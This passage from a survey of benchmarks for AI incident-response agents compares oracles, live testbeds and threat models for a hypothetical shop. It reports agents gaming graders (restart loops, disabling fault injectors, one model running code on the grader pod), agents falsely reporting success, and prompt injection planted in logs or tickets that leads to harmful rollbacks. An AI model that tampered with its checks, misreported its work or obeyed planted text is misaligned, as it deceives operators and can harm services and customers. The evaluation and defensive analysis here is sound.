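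| Benchmark | Task unit | Data | Oracle | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | A 30-minute window with a stated number of failures | 335 cases | Every requested element matches | 39% (RCAFlow) |
| Cloud-OpsBench | A fault in a Kubernetes system | 754 tasks on saved states | Root cause matches; evidence scored separately | 76% |
| RCAEval, second collection | An injected fault | 270 cases | True service ranked first | 82% (a simple rule) |
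| ITBench-AA | A Kubernetes incident | 59 tasks | Root-cause entities match | Below 50% |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which tested leading models in May. Readers can't use the table to rank the benchmarks by difficulty, let alone to rank the agents, because the scores come from different systems.

### How far simple rules get

The high score on RCAEval came from a rule that uses no language model. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) ran 16 conventional methods on OpenRCA, RCAEval and a third benchmark, PetShop. Ten were published methods, three were baselines that come with PetShop, and three were simple rules they added as a check. One of these rules finds metrics that jump well above their earlier level and identifies the component with the largest relative jump as the cause.

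On RCAEval's second collection, that rule ranked the right service first in 82% of cases, averaged over the three applications. CIRCA, the best of the published methods, did so in 66%. On PetShop, a supplied baseline had the best score in each of the four scenarios, though not always the same one. An agent could therefore score well on either benchmark without reasoning about how a fault spreads. The RCAEval methods also get a strong hint about timing, because their data window is centred on the moment of the fault.

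OpenRCA is much harder for methods of this kind. Under all-or-nothing scoring, none of the ones Hu and colleagues ran solved more than 16% of the cases in any part of the benchmark. Converting each method's list of suspicious metrics into OpenRCA's answer format may have lowered their scores, but the gap to RCAFlow's 39% is large, so OpenRCA seems to require more than finding the metric with the biggest jump.

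Hints can inflate a simple rule's score there too. On one of the market deployments, Gopal and Krishnan compared a rule that picks the largest anomalies with four causal-discovery methods, which try to infer from the data how metrics influence each other. When given the group of metrics to search, the rule beat all four methods and placed the right component in its top three 64.3% of the time. Without that hint, its top-three accuracy fell to 14.3%, close to chance.

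### One incident, three scores

In the slow checkout example, whether an agent's answer is marked correct can depend on the oracle. Suppose the new checkout release resends failed payment requests without pausing. The extra requests overload the payment service, so payment calls time out and customers wait. An agent might give any of four answers, and three plausible oracles would mark them differently.

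| Agent's answer | Must name the faulty service | Must name the faulty release | Must give the full causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service is overloaded | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The checkout service has run out of memory | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The new checkout release is to blame (no mechanism) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The new release floods the payment service with retries (evidence for each step) | Right | Right | Right |

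An agent might give these answers 20, 30, 30 and 20 times respectively across 100 incidents like this one. Its correct score would then be 80% if it had to name the service, 50% if it had to name the release, and 20% if it had to give the chain.

Which one the shop needs depends on how it plans to use the agent. Naming the service is enough to alert the right team. Naming the release tells an engineer what to undo. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' definition of a root cause, because the release is the earliest thing an operator could have acted on. The chain is the best protection against an agent that always names the latest release. Such an agent would often be right, but if the real cause were an expired security certificate, it would roll back a harmless release.

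RCAEval has a service oracle, and OpenRCA 2.0 has the labels needed for a chain oracle. The original OpenRCA doesn't fit neatly anywhere in the table. A reason such as "container read I/O load" describes what went wrong inside a component, but not the change that caused it. An agent that correctly blamed a new release could lose the point if the list of allowed reasons had no entry for it.

A compromise is to score the evidence as well as the answer. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a component label alone can't separate reasoning from "keyword luck". In its AIOps2025 dataset of 400 cases, agents get credit for both the component and the key evidence in their reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore score lower, but someone still has to decide which evidence was key, and two engineers may reach the same correct diagnosis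 by different routes.

### Why agreed tasks are hard to build from records

Companies have good reasons not to publish incident records, which can reveal weaknesses and customer details. Bilal and colleagues cite studies of 40,000 and 100,000 incidents, while OpenRCA has 335. Xu and colleagues took their failures from a public competition and had language models write the questions, because real ones are usually unavailable. The label "enterprise" is also open to doubt. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) traces the market data, which make up 148 of the 335 cases, to Online Boutique, an open-source application that RCAEval also uses.

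A change in the telemetry a system records can sharply reduce a method's accuracy. BARO, a published method, ranked the correct service first in 74% of the Online Boutique cases in RCAEval's first collection, but only 14% in the second. The second collection also recorded disk activity, and Hu and colleagues found that BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of 90 cases, regardless of the actual fault.

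The way a benchmark packages its data can have a similar effect. For two applications, RCAEval supplies both a full and a reduced table of metrics. Its documentation matches the reduced table, but its software reads the full one. On one of these applications, CIRCA beats another method, RCD, by 32 percentage points with the reduced table and loses by 10 points with the full one. Two laboratories could therefore both follow the release and publish opposite conclusions. Hu and colleagues also found that a newer version of a software library made a third method return its input columns in their original order, without any error message. A stable set of tasks should exclude such failures of repeatability, and careful packaging could prevent most of them.

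*Disputed and multiple causes.* Xu and colleagues asked three engineers to check whether the telemetry supported each label. They removed 77 of 412 failures (19%) because the data were missing, indicated no cause, or indicated a different cause from the label. This cleaning was sensible, but it also removed the incidents in which an investigator should say that the evidence is insufficient. Some weak labels may also remain. Gopal and Krishnan warn that a model that already has the answer can build a chain of evidence that the data alone would not single out, and engineers checking a label could make the same mistake.

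People can also disagree about the cause when the facts are clear. In the checkout case, the payment team could have capped incoming requests, so the missing cap is arguably a second cause. Introducing faults deliberately doesn't remove the ambiguity if several overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, a live benchmark by Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, were compatible with more than one active fault.

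*Repeated incidents.* The same problem often returns, and Bilal and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can end up in both an agent's development data and its test data. They recommend splitting cases by date and checking for overlap. In OpenRCA, 335 failures share 28 reasons, an average of 12 cases each, so a random split would put most kinds of failure in both sets. Gopal and Krishnan avoided the most obvious overlap by testing their rules on a separate deployment, but its faults were of the same kinds.

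*Exposure in training.* OpenRCA's questions and answers are public, and some of the failures date from 2021, so a model trained since then may have seen them. RCAFlow did far worse without its knowledge base, which suggests that its model, DeepSeek-V3, had not simply memorised the answers, but this is indirect evidence about one model. Xu and colleagues planned to keep adding data to reduce the risk of memorisation, though new cases also make scores harder to compare from year to year.

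### What a replay can and cannot test

A replay can give every agent the same incident and the same answers to the same queries, so it is well suited to comparing how agents investigate. Researchers can count wasted queries, check whether the agent looked at the decisive log line, and withhold some telemetry to see whether it reports that the evidence is insufficient. They can also include periods when nothing went wrong. ORCA-bench, another benchmark in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, has 195 such cases alongside 884 incidents. The weakest model tested on it invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

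The low cost makes large studies possible. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* covers 48,000 simulated runs with six models on two sets of recorded data, and sorts the mistakes into 16 types of reasoning failure, such as prolonged speculation. A language model labelled the mistakes, so the counts depend partly on how accurate its labels are.

Diagnosing a recorded incident is still easier than diagnosing a live one. Zhao and colleagues rate a replay of production incidents above a test on constructed faults because the mix of problems is more realistic, but they note that it "retains hindsight". OpenRCA's questions, for example, give the agent a 30-minute window in which a failure occurred and the number of failures to look for. An on-call engineer has to work all of that out from alerts.

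The larger limit is that a recording can't show what the agent's actions would have done. Suppose the agent in a replay decides to roll back the checkout release 20 minutes into the incident. The recording contains only what happened after the shop's engineers took their own actions, so the response times in it stay high and the agent appears to have failed. If the engineers rolled back at the same moment, the agent appears to have succeeded, even if its command would have targeted the wrong release. The recording also can't show whether the old version could still read the database.

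Graders can compare a proposed action with the one the engineers took, but several actions may have been good, and the engineers may not have chosen the best one. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a sound action. Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark called R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

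## Tests on running systems

In a live benchmark, researchers run a small copy of a service, break it, and let the agent try to repair it. They can then check things a recording can't show, such as whether the shop still works after the agent rolls back the checkout release. Bilal and colleagues describe five steps of realism, and this is the fourth, just below a trial on part of a real service. Live tests are harder to repeat than tests on recordings.

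### How a live benchmark works

Most live benchmarks use Kubernetes, which runs each copy of a program in a unit called a pod. To turn the slow checkout into a test, researchers would go through six steps:

1. *Deploy* the shop's services on a fresh group of machines and wait until they are healthy.
2. *Generate traffic* from simulated customers, so that faults and repairs have visible effects.
3. *Inject a fault*, for example by releasing a checkout version that resends failed payments without pausing.
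4. *Give the agent its tools* and a time limit, and record every command.
5. *Judge the result* from the agent's written diagnosis, the state of the system, or both.
6. *Reset* everything, so that damage from one attempt doesn't carry over to the next.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, write a test problem as four parts:

P = (E, I, F, O)

E is the environment, I is the interface the agent uses, F is the set of faults and O is the set of oracles. Two benchmarks that inject the same checkout fault can differ in the other three parts, and therefore in their scores.

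Many researchers inject faults with chaos-engineering tools that kill pods or drop network traffic directly. Clark and colleagues object that these tools create symptoms without a defect, so the only real repair is to switch off the tool. A checkout release with bad retry code, by contrast, contains a defect that an agent can fix.

### AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym

AIOpsLab comes from Microsoft Research and several universities. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) credits it with the first standardised way to test whether an agent can reliably diagnose faults in a Kubernetes system. The AIOpsLab paper calls using agents to handle whole incidents "AgentOps", which adds to the confusion over that word. Other researchers have reused the framework, including in *RIVA* (2026), which tests agents that look for unintended configuration changes.

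AIOpsLab has 48 tasks covering detection, localisation, root cause analysis and mitigation, and it scores these stages separately. Clark and colleagues argue that a real incident is a single loop in which early evidence and actions shape later decisions. They also criticise AIOpsLab for requiring agents to work through its own controller. The controller follows a pattern called ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, so developers must adapt other kinds of agent first.

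ITBench covers several kinds of IT work. Fu and colleagues count 42 site reliability scenarios among its 94, while Clark and colleagues refer to 36. The two teams may have used different releases, but readers can't tell from the name "ITBench" alone which set produced a score. ITBench counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears.

SREGym, first posted in May 2026, has 90 problems. Clark and colleagues took 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench, built 43 similar ones, and added 13 with kinds of failure missing from the older benchmarks. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and can run any command in the standard Kubernetes command-line tool. It submits a written diagnosis, then signals when it has finished the repair.

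The tests covered Stratus, an agent built for operations, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times without noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the fault) and three times with it. The table gives success rates for both conditions.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in one run |
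|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

After a correct diagnosis, agents repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and the noise. After a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired it 22% to 62% of the time. Some agents noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, while others matched the symptoms to a familiar fix without understanding the cause.

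Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis score. Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they saw. In one problem, a shop's frontend lacked a required setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. One focused instead on a low memory limit elsewhere, and the other on the tracing system.

Several of the new problems resemble the slow checkout. In one, a hotel-booking application stops waiting for each internal request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief shortage of computing power makes requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. Engineers call this self-sustaining overload a metastable failure, and correcting the faulty setting may not be enough to end it. Agents sometimes restored the service by correcting a setting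 and restarting programs, but none identified both interacting causes in any problem of this type.

### Repairs that have to last

*Incident-Arena*, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, requires a repair to hold after the agent has finished. Its 20 tasks use two open-source business applications and a chat system that the team modelled on Slack. The agent has narrower permissions than in SREGym. In some tasks it has only a few diagnostic and repair tools, while in others it can also look inside selected pods or edit and rebuild one service.

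The agent has an hour to repair the fault. Simulated traffic then continues for three minutes while an "outcome gate" checks response times, errors and the share of requests that succeed. A "safety gate" restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent left protected data intact and changed only what the task allowed. A trial passes only if it clears both gates, and the judging doesn't use a language model. The agent doesn't have to name the cause correctly, because the team found its own automatic checks of written diagnoses too brittle.

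Fu and colleagues ran ten models on every task, three times at each available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 trials. The agent passed both gates in 1,139 trials (38%) and only one gate in another 1,236. With a single gate, the pass rate would have been 46% or 71%, depending on which gate they kept.

Agents carried out every action in the reference repair in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of those trials passed. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still clearing. Others made further changes that undid their success, for example by raising a connection limit past its safe maximum. When agents made no further change after the full repair, 70% of trials passed, compared with 53% when they did. An engineer supervising such an agent may need to watch what it does after the service recovers.

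GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of its trials across all reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. Fu and colleagues give Astra's best single setting as 60%, 64.3% and 65% in different places. Their failure analysis covers 1,948 trials, which would leave 1,052 passes instead of 1,139. These inconsistencies don't change the overall picture, but a gap of a few points doesn't mean much.

DevOps-Gym is only partly a live benchmark. Its more than 700 tasks cover building, monitoring, repairing and testing software in code repositories and containers (isolated packages in which programs run). According to Fu and colleagues, it grades the code change or written diagnosis an agent submits. An agent could therefore pass by correcting the retry code, even though someone would still have to release the correction and check whether the checkout recovered.

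### An on-call shift instead of an incident

SREGym and Incident-Arena include problems with several faults, but each attempt is still a separate episode in which the agent knows something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon*, which Tian and colleagues published in September 2026, is closer to a busy shift on call. About 60 faults arrive over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and then no new ones arrive for half an hour. On average, about six are active at once. The agent starts a session every two minutes, receives all the alerts so far, and has 110 seconds to work. It can keep notes between sessions, but it is not told when a fault begins.

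Many of the faults come from software changes. The researchers write a plausible update with a hidden defect, confirm that it passes the service's own tests, and release it through the normal pipeline. In one example, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects valid prices below one dollar. The agent has 19 tools, including ones to roll back the release, change a setting, or write, build and release a corrected version. A policy layer checks every change, and the more powerful tools work only if the agent cites an incident it has already reported.

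This design tests abilities that a single-fault episode mostly leaves out. The agent has to notice a problem, work out which alerts belong together, and decide what to fix first, since time spent on one fault delays work on the others. It also has to account for the effects of its earlier actions. If the checkout agent restarts the payment service at 9:05 and a second release slows the shop's search page at 9:20, the agent needs to remember the restart, or it may blame the new release for disruption that the restart caused.

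Each fault earns credit in three stages:

Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

N is the number of faults. For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent linked its alerts to an incident, *b* is 1 if the agent named the responsible service and the faulty code or setting, and *c* is 1 if the agent repaired the fault in time. Each is otherwise 0. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation at any point in the run, such as reading protected secrets, *d* is 1, which halves the whole score.

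A method that investigated perfectly but never repaired anything would score 66.7 under this formula, well above the best result so far. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent, which groups most alerts by fixed rules and calls a model once per session, scored highest with 41.3. A scripted runbook that uses no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

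Two runs show what went wrong. In both, a release pointed to a program image that didn't exist, and the right response was a rollback. Keep-agent rolled back about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. Claude Code also identified the affected service, but it first tried two settings that didn't help and a change that the policy layer rejected. By the time it rolled back, the benchmark was about to remove the fault, so the repair came too late to count.

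Deadlines like this one probably explain part of the low repair rate. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes, so the agent has only a handful of sessions to find and fix it. Tian and colleagues also ran a simple ReAct agent in shorter tests where faults stayed until the end. It repaired half of the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% in the full marathon. The shorter tests differed in other ways too, so they don't isolate the effect of the workload. The researchers deliberately made the schedule more intense than a typical hour, so a low score is better evidence of how an agent handles overload than of how it handles ordinary work.

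The score also leaves out most harm to customers. Tian and colleagues measure that separately, by comparing failed and slow requests with a run in which no agent acted. The scripted runbook left customers about 11% worse off than doing nothing, yet it still ranked second by score. The comparison is imprecise. An agent named ORBIT never changed the system, so its result should have matched doing nothing, but it was 7% better with one model and 1% better with the other.

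### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Benchmark | Problems | What the agent does | What counts as success | Do side effects lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 | Detects, locates, explains or mitigates a fault, as separate tasks | The diagnosis matches a label; every service is up after a mitigation | No rule stated |
| ITBench (site reliability part) | 42 or 36, by different counts | Diagnoses and mitigates | The diagnosis matches a map of how the failure spread; the alert clears | No rule stated |
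| SREGym | 90 | Diagnoses, then mitigates | A language model accepts the diagnosis; the fault is gone and the system is healthy | No rule stated |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run, from a catalogue of 700 | Watches alerts, groups them, finds causes and repairs them | Partial credit for each of three stages | Halved for a forbidden operation |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | Repairs | The service recovers under traffic and the repair lasts | Yes, the trial fails |
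| DevOps-Gym | More than 700 | Builds, monitors, repairs and tests software | The submitted change or diagnosis is correct | In some tasks |

The best results on the three newest operations benchmarks are 61% on SREGym, 41 on SRE-Marathon and 59% on Incident-Arena. These scores can't be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty because they measure different things. The SREGym score is the share of runs with both a correct diagnosis and a repair. The SRE-Marathon score is mostly partial credit for faults that were never repaired. Incident-Arena does not score the diagnosis, but it counts a repair as a failure if it doesn't last.

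The models differ as well. Claude Code was tested on all three benchmarks, but with different models each time, and no model was tested on all three. Even if one had been, its scores would still differ because the oracles differ. For example, an agent that only restarts slow services could clear an ITBench alert and pass AIOpsLab's check that everything is running, but it would fail Incident-Arena as soon as the fault returned.

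### Variation between runs and versions

Repeated runs show how much luck affects a score. On SREGym without noise, Claude Code scored 60.7% and Stratus 54.8%. Each score comes from 270 runs, so even if the runs were independent, chance could produce a gap of about eight points between two equally good agents. The 5.9-point lead is therefore too small to show that Claude Code is better.

Smaller groups of problems can give strange results. On the 13 new kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded in 28% of runs in a quiet system and 49% with noise. Noise shouldn't make hard faults easier, but with only 39 runs in each condition, a gap of 20 points can arise by chance. The same caution applies to the sharp drop that Clark and colleagues report from familiar faults to new ones, although three of the four combinations of agent and model fell by more than 30 points, which is hard to attribute to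 chance.

Repeating tasks can't make up for having too few of them. On Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra's 59% has a 95% interval of 43% to 74%, which overlaps heavily with Claude Opus 5.5's. If Astra had a 59% chance on each task, it would pass the same task three times in a row about 21% of the time (0.59³). Fu and colleagues report an actual figure of 41%, because Astra passed three tasks every time and never passed four others. Running the same 20 tasks again would measure its pass rate on each one more precisely, but adding new tasks would help more, because repeats don't show how Astra handles other tasks.

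SRE-Marathon has the opposite problem, with many faults but few repeats. Tian and colleagues ran the ReAct agent on three fault schedules for the same application, and it scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0. One schedule also ran on a different group of machines. The main comparison used the same schedules for every method, which is fair, but each method ran only once per application with each model, so it is unknown how much the winning score of 41.3 would change on a second run.

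Software versions are easier to control. Tian and colleagues and Fu and colleagues fix the exact versions of the applications they deploy. In each experiment, Fu and colleagues also test every task with a scripted correct repair, which must pass, and an agent that does nothing, which must fail, so a task that has drifted should show up quickly. This check takes few resources, and other live benchmarks could easily copy it.

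The agents change too. Fu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 with a newer release of Claude Code than they used for Anthropic's other models, so the newer release might account for a small part of its lead over those models. The same benchmark name can also refer to different sets of problems. SREGym has 90 problems in the paper, but a public leaderboard called SREGym-Lite uses 21. To reproduce a score, another laboratory would need to know the versions of the benchmark, the agent program and the model.

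### When the grader is wrong

A grader can mark correct answers wrong. AIOpsLab compares diagnoses with fixed labels, and Clark and colleagues found that agents often gave correct answers that didn't match the expected words. In SRE-Marathon, a correct cause in unexpected words also scores zero. Tian and colleagues accept this weakness because exact matching lets anyone recompute the score from the recorded run.

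SREGym uses a language model as the judge instead. The judge answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what it is, and how far its effects reach. A diagnosis needs at least seven "yes" answers to pass, so it can't pass if it completely misses one of the three subjects. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge agreed with a human expert 95% of the time.

That is a good result, but it depends on the judge. Two other models agreed with the expert only 85% and 88% of the time, although they agreed with each other 97% of the time. Clark and colleagues take the agreement between models as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge, but it could equally mean that the two models make the same mistakes. The usual judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also marks agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a slight preference for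 its own answers.

A different difficulty is that some faults have several valid repairs. For the slow checkout, an engineer could roll back the release, lower the number of retries, or cap requests to the payment service. An oracle that checks only whether customers are being served will accept all three, but it will also accept a restart that works for ten minutes. An oracle that requires a rollback will reject the other two repairs. SRE-Marathon credits a rollback and a corrected patch equally. Incident-Arena lists the settings an agent may change, and in 448 failed trials the agent changed something else. Most of those changes were in an unrelated part of the system, but 70 involved a neighbouring setting in the right part, and some of these may have been reasonable repairs the task's designers didn't expect.

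Other graders accept work that repairs nothing. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts pods can pass eight of 18 ITBench mitigation problems by clearing the alert. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can also find the program that injects the fault and disable it. Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues cite a finding on SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, that 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own test suite.

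An agent can unintentionally mislead a grader that relies on the agent's report. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported success after a test happened to pass in the brief gap before the fault returned. The outcome checks marked all 11 trials as failures. On the ordinary version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 trials.

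Some attempts are more deliberate. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the pod that contained the grader. Fu and colleagues blame their own setup, which left out information about what the agent had to submit. It is unclear how common such behaviour is. When they had several models review the same 2,272 trials for signs of cheating, GPT-6 Astra flagged 68% and Claude Opus 5 flagged 15%. Their finding that every model often tried to cheat relies on Astra's stricter judgement, so it needs human review.

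### Saturation

A benchmark saturates when the best agents score so highly that it no longer separates them. The older live benchmarks are partly saturated. In a quiet system, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 mitigated 83% of the 34 problems that SREGym took from AIOpsLab and ITBench. It both diagnosed the problem correctly and mitigated it in only 64% of runs, so these problems are still useful for comparing how well agents diagnose. On the 13 new kinds of failure, it did both in 18% of runs.

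Newer models may improve on those low scores. Clark and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the Incident-Arena results include much newer models. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of its Incident-Arena trials, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%. The gain was smaller for GPT-6 Sol, whose pass rate was only two percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More reasoning time made little difference to pass rates. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

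Benchmark designers can respond by adding problems. SREGym's fault types and services can combine in 3,623 ways, and its current problems use only 2.5% of them. New problems keep the test difficult but, as with OpenRCA, make scores harder to compare over time. Designers could avoid this by including a fixed group of problems in every edition and reporting the score on that group separately.

### What a good score supports

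A good score on a live benchmark is evidence that an agent can find and repair certain injected faults in a small system, with the tools it had during the test. The shop could use this evidence to choose between agents, especially the results for faults like those it sees in its own system. An agent that can't recover from retry storms shouldn't control the shop's traffic, even if its overall average is high.

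Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0, an untested idea, to E4, a controlled trial in production that measures both recovery and harm. Tests with injected faults belong to E1, which supports comparisons of accuracy but not claims about natural failures. Only E4 evidence shows that an agent improves outcomes. Zhao and colleagues warn that readers may mistake success in a sandbox for evidence that an agent can work alone in production.

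Clark and colleagues call a high SREGym score "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that an agent is safe to give production access. The score is clearly not sufficient, since their largest application has 40 services and large companies commonly run thousands. But calling it necessary seems too strong, because an agent that can only roll back the latest checkout release doesn't need to diagnose a failing disk.

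The benchmarks also do little to measure restraint. SREGym, SRE-Marathon and Incident-Arena give no credit for handing an incident to a person, which is often the right decision when the evidence is unclear. Incident-Arena and SREGym include no cases where the correct response is to change nothing. AIOpsLab has two problems without a fault, but it grades only whether the agent notices that nothing is wrong. None of these tests includes an attacker who plants instructions in a ticket or log.

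Rare harm is especially hard to rule out. Suppose an agent completes 60 trials, three on each of 20 tasks, and never takes a damaging action. Even if the trials were independent and resembled the shop's own incidents, the true rate of damaging actions could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, a shop with 200 incidents a year would have about ten in which the agent made things worse.

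## Threat models and attack experiments

None of the live benchmarks tests an agent against someone trying to mislead it. Operators have to consider this because an operations agent has permissions that most people who can write to its inputs do not. For example, a customer of the shop can't roll back the checkout release directly, but could in effect do so by getting the agent to read text that leads it to roll back.

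Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. Norm Hardy named it in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't need access to the directory because the compiler used its own authority on the user's behalf.

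One remedy is to check the requester's permissions instead of the deputy's. This is hard to do with an operations agent because its decisions rarely have a single requester. The checkout agent may base a rollback on a customer's ticket, a log line, a runbook and a graph of response times. Bilal and colleagues therefore recommend treating operational records as potentially hostile from the start and giving each tool the least privilege it needs.

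### Assets, attackers and trust zones

Their threat model starts with what an operator needs to protect. Besides the secrets in logs and tickets, Bilal and colleagues name three assets:

- true knowledge of what is happening in the system;
- the integrity of changes, including what someone applied, where and why;
- a working response process, so that on-call staff can still diagnose problems and act.

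The third is easy to overlook because an attacker who gets the agent to refuse every ticket changes nothing in the shop's software. But an outage will last longer if the staff depend on the agent.

They describe an attacker as a set of capabilities, goals and reachable surfaces:

Θ = (C, G, S)

G stands for goals here, not for gates as in their autonomy ladder. One attacker on the shop might be a customer who can enter text in a delivery address (capability), wants the shop to run an old version with a security flaw (goal), and can reach the agent through the logs (surface). Another might be an employee who can edit runbooks. A defence that stops the customer may not stop the employee, so security testers should specify which attacker they tested against.

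Finally, they divide the system into four zones:

1. *Untrusted inputs* include tickets, outside documents, chat transcripts and log lines that users can influence.
2. *Semi-trusted evidence* includes runbooks, reviews of past incidents and records of normal behaviour, which are useful but may be out of date or poisoned.
3. *Privileged tools* can restart services, change the network or update tickets.
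4. *Verification and governance* covers policies, validators, simulators, approvals and audit records.

The main design rule is that the model must have no way around the fourth zone.

Some inputs are hard to place in these zones. Bilal and colleagues treat tickets as untrusted here, but rank them with runbooks as advisory elsewhere in the survey. A ticket from the shop's own database engineer probably deserves more trust than one from an anonymous customer, so it may be better to assign trust by author than by document type. The zones also omit the status messages that tools return and metrics, which outsiders can influence just by sending traffic.

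Bilal and colleagues then match six threats to controls and measurements. The threats are injected instructions, poisoned documents, documents that block the agent's work, manipulated telemetry, misused tools and stolen data. They recommend running attacked and clean versions of the same tasks and reporting results for both. The clean runs are essential because an agent could resist every attempt to make it take a harmful action by refusing all work.

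### The checkout agent, tool by tool

The next table applies this model to the checkout agent. The shop is hypothetical, so the entries are inferred from the earlier description of its tools. The last column lists checks the shop could add.

| Tool | Who can influence its inputs | What it can change | Possible check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query metrics | Anyone who can send traffic to the shop | Nothing | Compare with measurements taken by a separate monitoring system |
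| Search logs | Customers, through any text that a program records | Nothing | Mask the fields that customers can write |
| Read tickets and runbooks | Customers and staff who file tickets; staff who edit runbooks | Nothing | Label each text with its author; require a second person to review runbook edits |
| Roll back a release | The agent, which picks the version; anyone who can alter stored releases | The version that customers use | Block versions with known security flaws; test that the old version can read the database; require an engineer's approval |
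| Shift traffic | The agent, which picks the destination; anyone who can falsify the second site's health reports | Which site serves customers | Confirm spare capacity; limit how much traffic can move at once |

The danger in the table comes from how the tools connect. The tools that outsiders can easily influence change nothing themselves, but they can pass planted text to the agent, which supplies most of the inputs to the tools that do make changes. For example, planted text can enter through a log search and lead to a rollback. A security review that approved each tool separately would miss this danger.

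Removing the last two tools would reduce the risk but not end it. An engineer might still follow the agent's bad advice, or the agent might copy a password from a log into a ticket that a customer can read.

A gate on the rollback tool also needs checks that can catch a harmful rollback. Bilal and colleagues propose allowing a change only if policy permits it, the resulting system passes its checks, and the evidence for the change is intact. A rollback to an old version with a security flaw could easily pass the first two tests, since the organization allows rollbacks and the old version works. Stopping it would take either a reliable test of the evidence or a specific rule against vulnerable versions.

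### What the general catalogues cover

Operators don't have to write a threat model from nothing, because several organisations publish catalogues of threats to AI systems.

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, poisoned memory and cascading failures. ATLAS, maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and groups them by the attacker's immediate purpose. The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO framework divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats to each. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so it is the closest in form to the model above.

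These catalogues are a good source for common threats such as hidden instructions and misused tools, but they are less helpful with three problems that are particularly important in operations. The entries below are interpretations, since the catalogues use broad categories that can fit many cases.

| Catalogue | Falsified telemetry | Refusal that stalls incident response | Unsafe state partway through a rollout |
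|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | No separate entry; fits partly under hijacked goals or poisoned context | No separate entry | No separate entry; cascading failures come closest |
| MITRE ATLAS | Fits partly under prompt injection and poisoned data | Covers denial of service, but not stalled incident response specifically | Not covered |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Covers tampering with monitoring data, mainly data about the AI system itself | Covers denial of service, but not stalled incident response specifically | Not covered |
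| NIST | Fits partly under indirect prompt injection | Covers attacks on availability, including ones that use hidden instructions | Not covered |

Falsified telemetry does not fit well in the category of prompt injection because it need not contain an instruction. For example, if an attacker makes a payment service's error rate look high, the agent may roll back a healthy release based on the false numbers alone.

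The unsafe intermediate state can arise during a rollback that an engineer was right to order, which helps to explain why catalogues of attacks leave it out. While the shop rolls back its checkout service, some copies run the old version and others run the new one. If the two versions write orders in different formats, they may corrupt the database even though either version would be safe alone.

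A general catalogue also can't list who can write to the shop's logs. A team could read all of OWASP's entries and still not know that the checkout program records delivery addresses. The operator can take much of the vocabulary for a threat model from the catalogues but has to write the list of inputs itself.

### False evidence in telemetry

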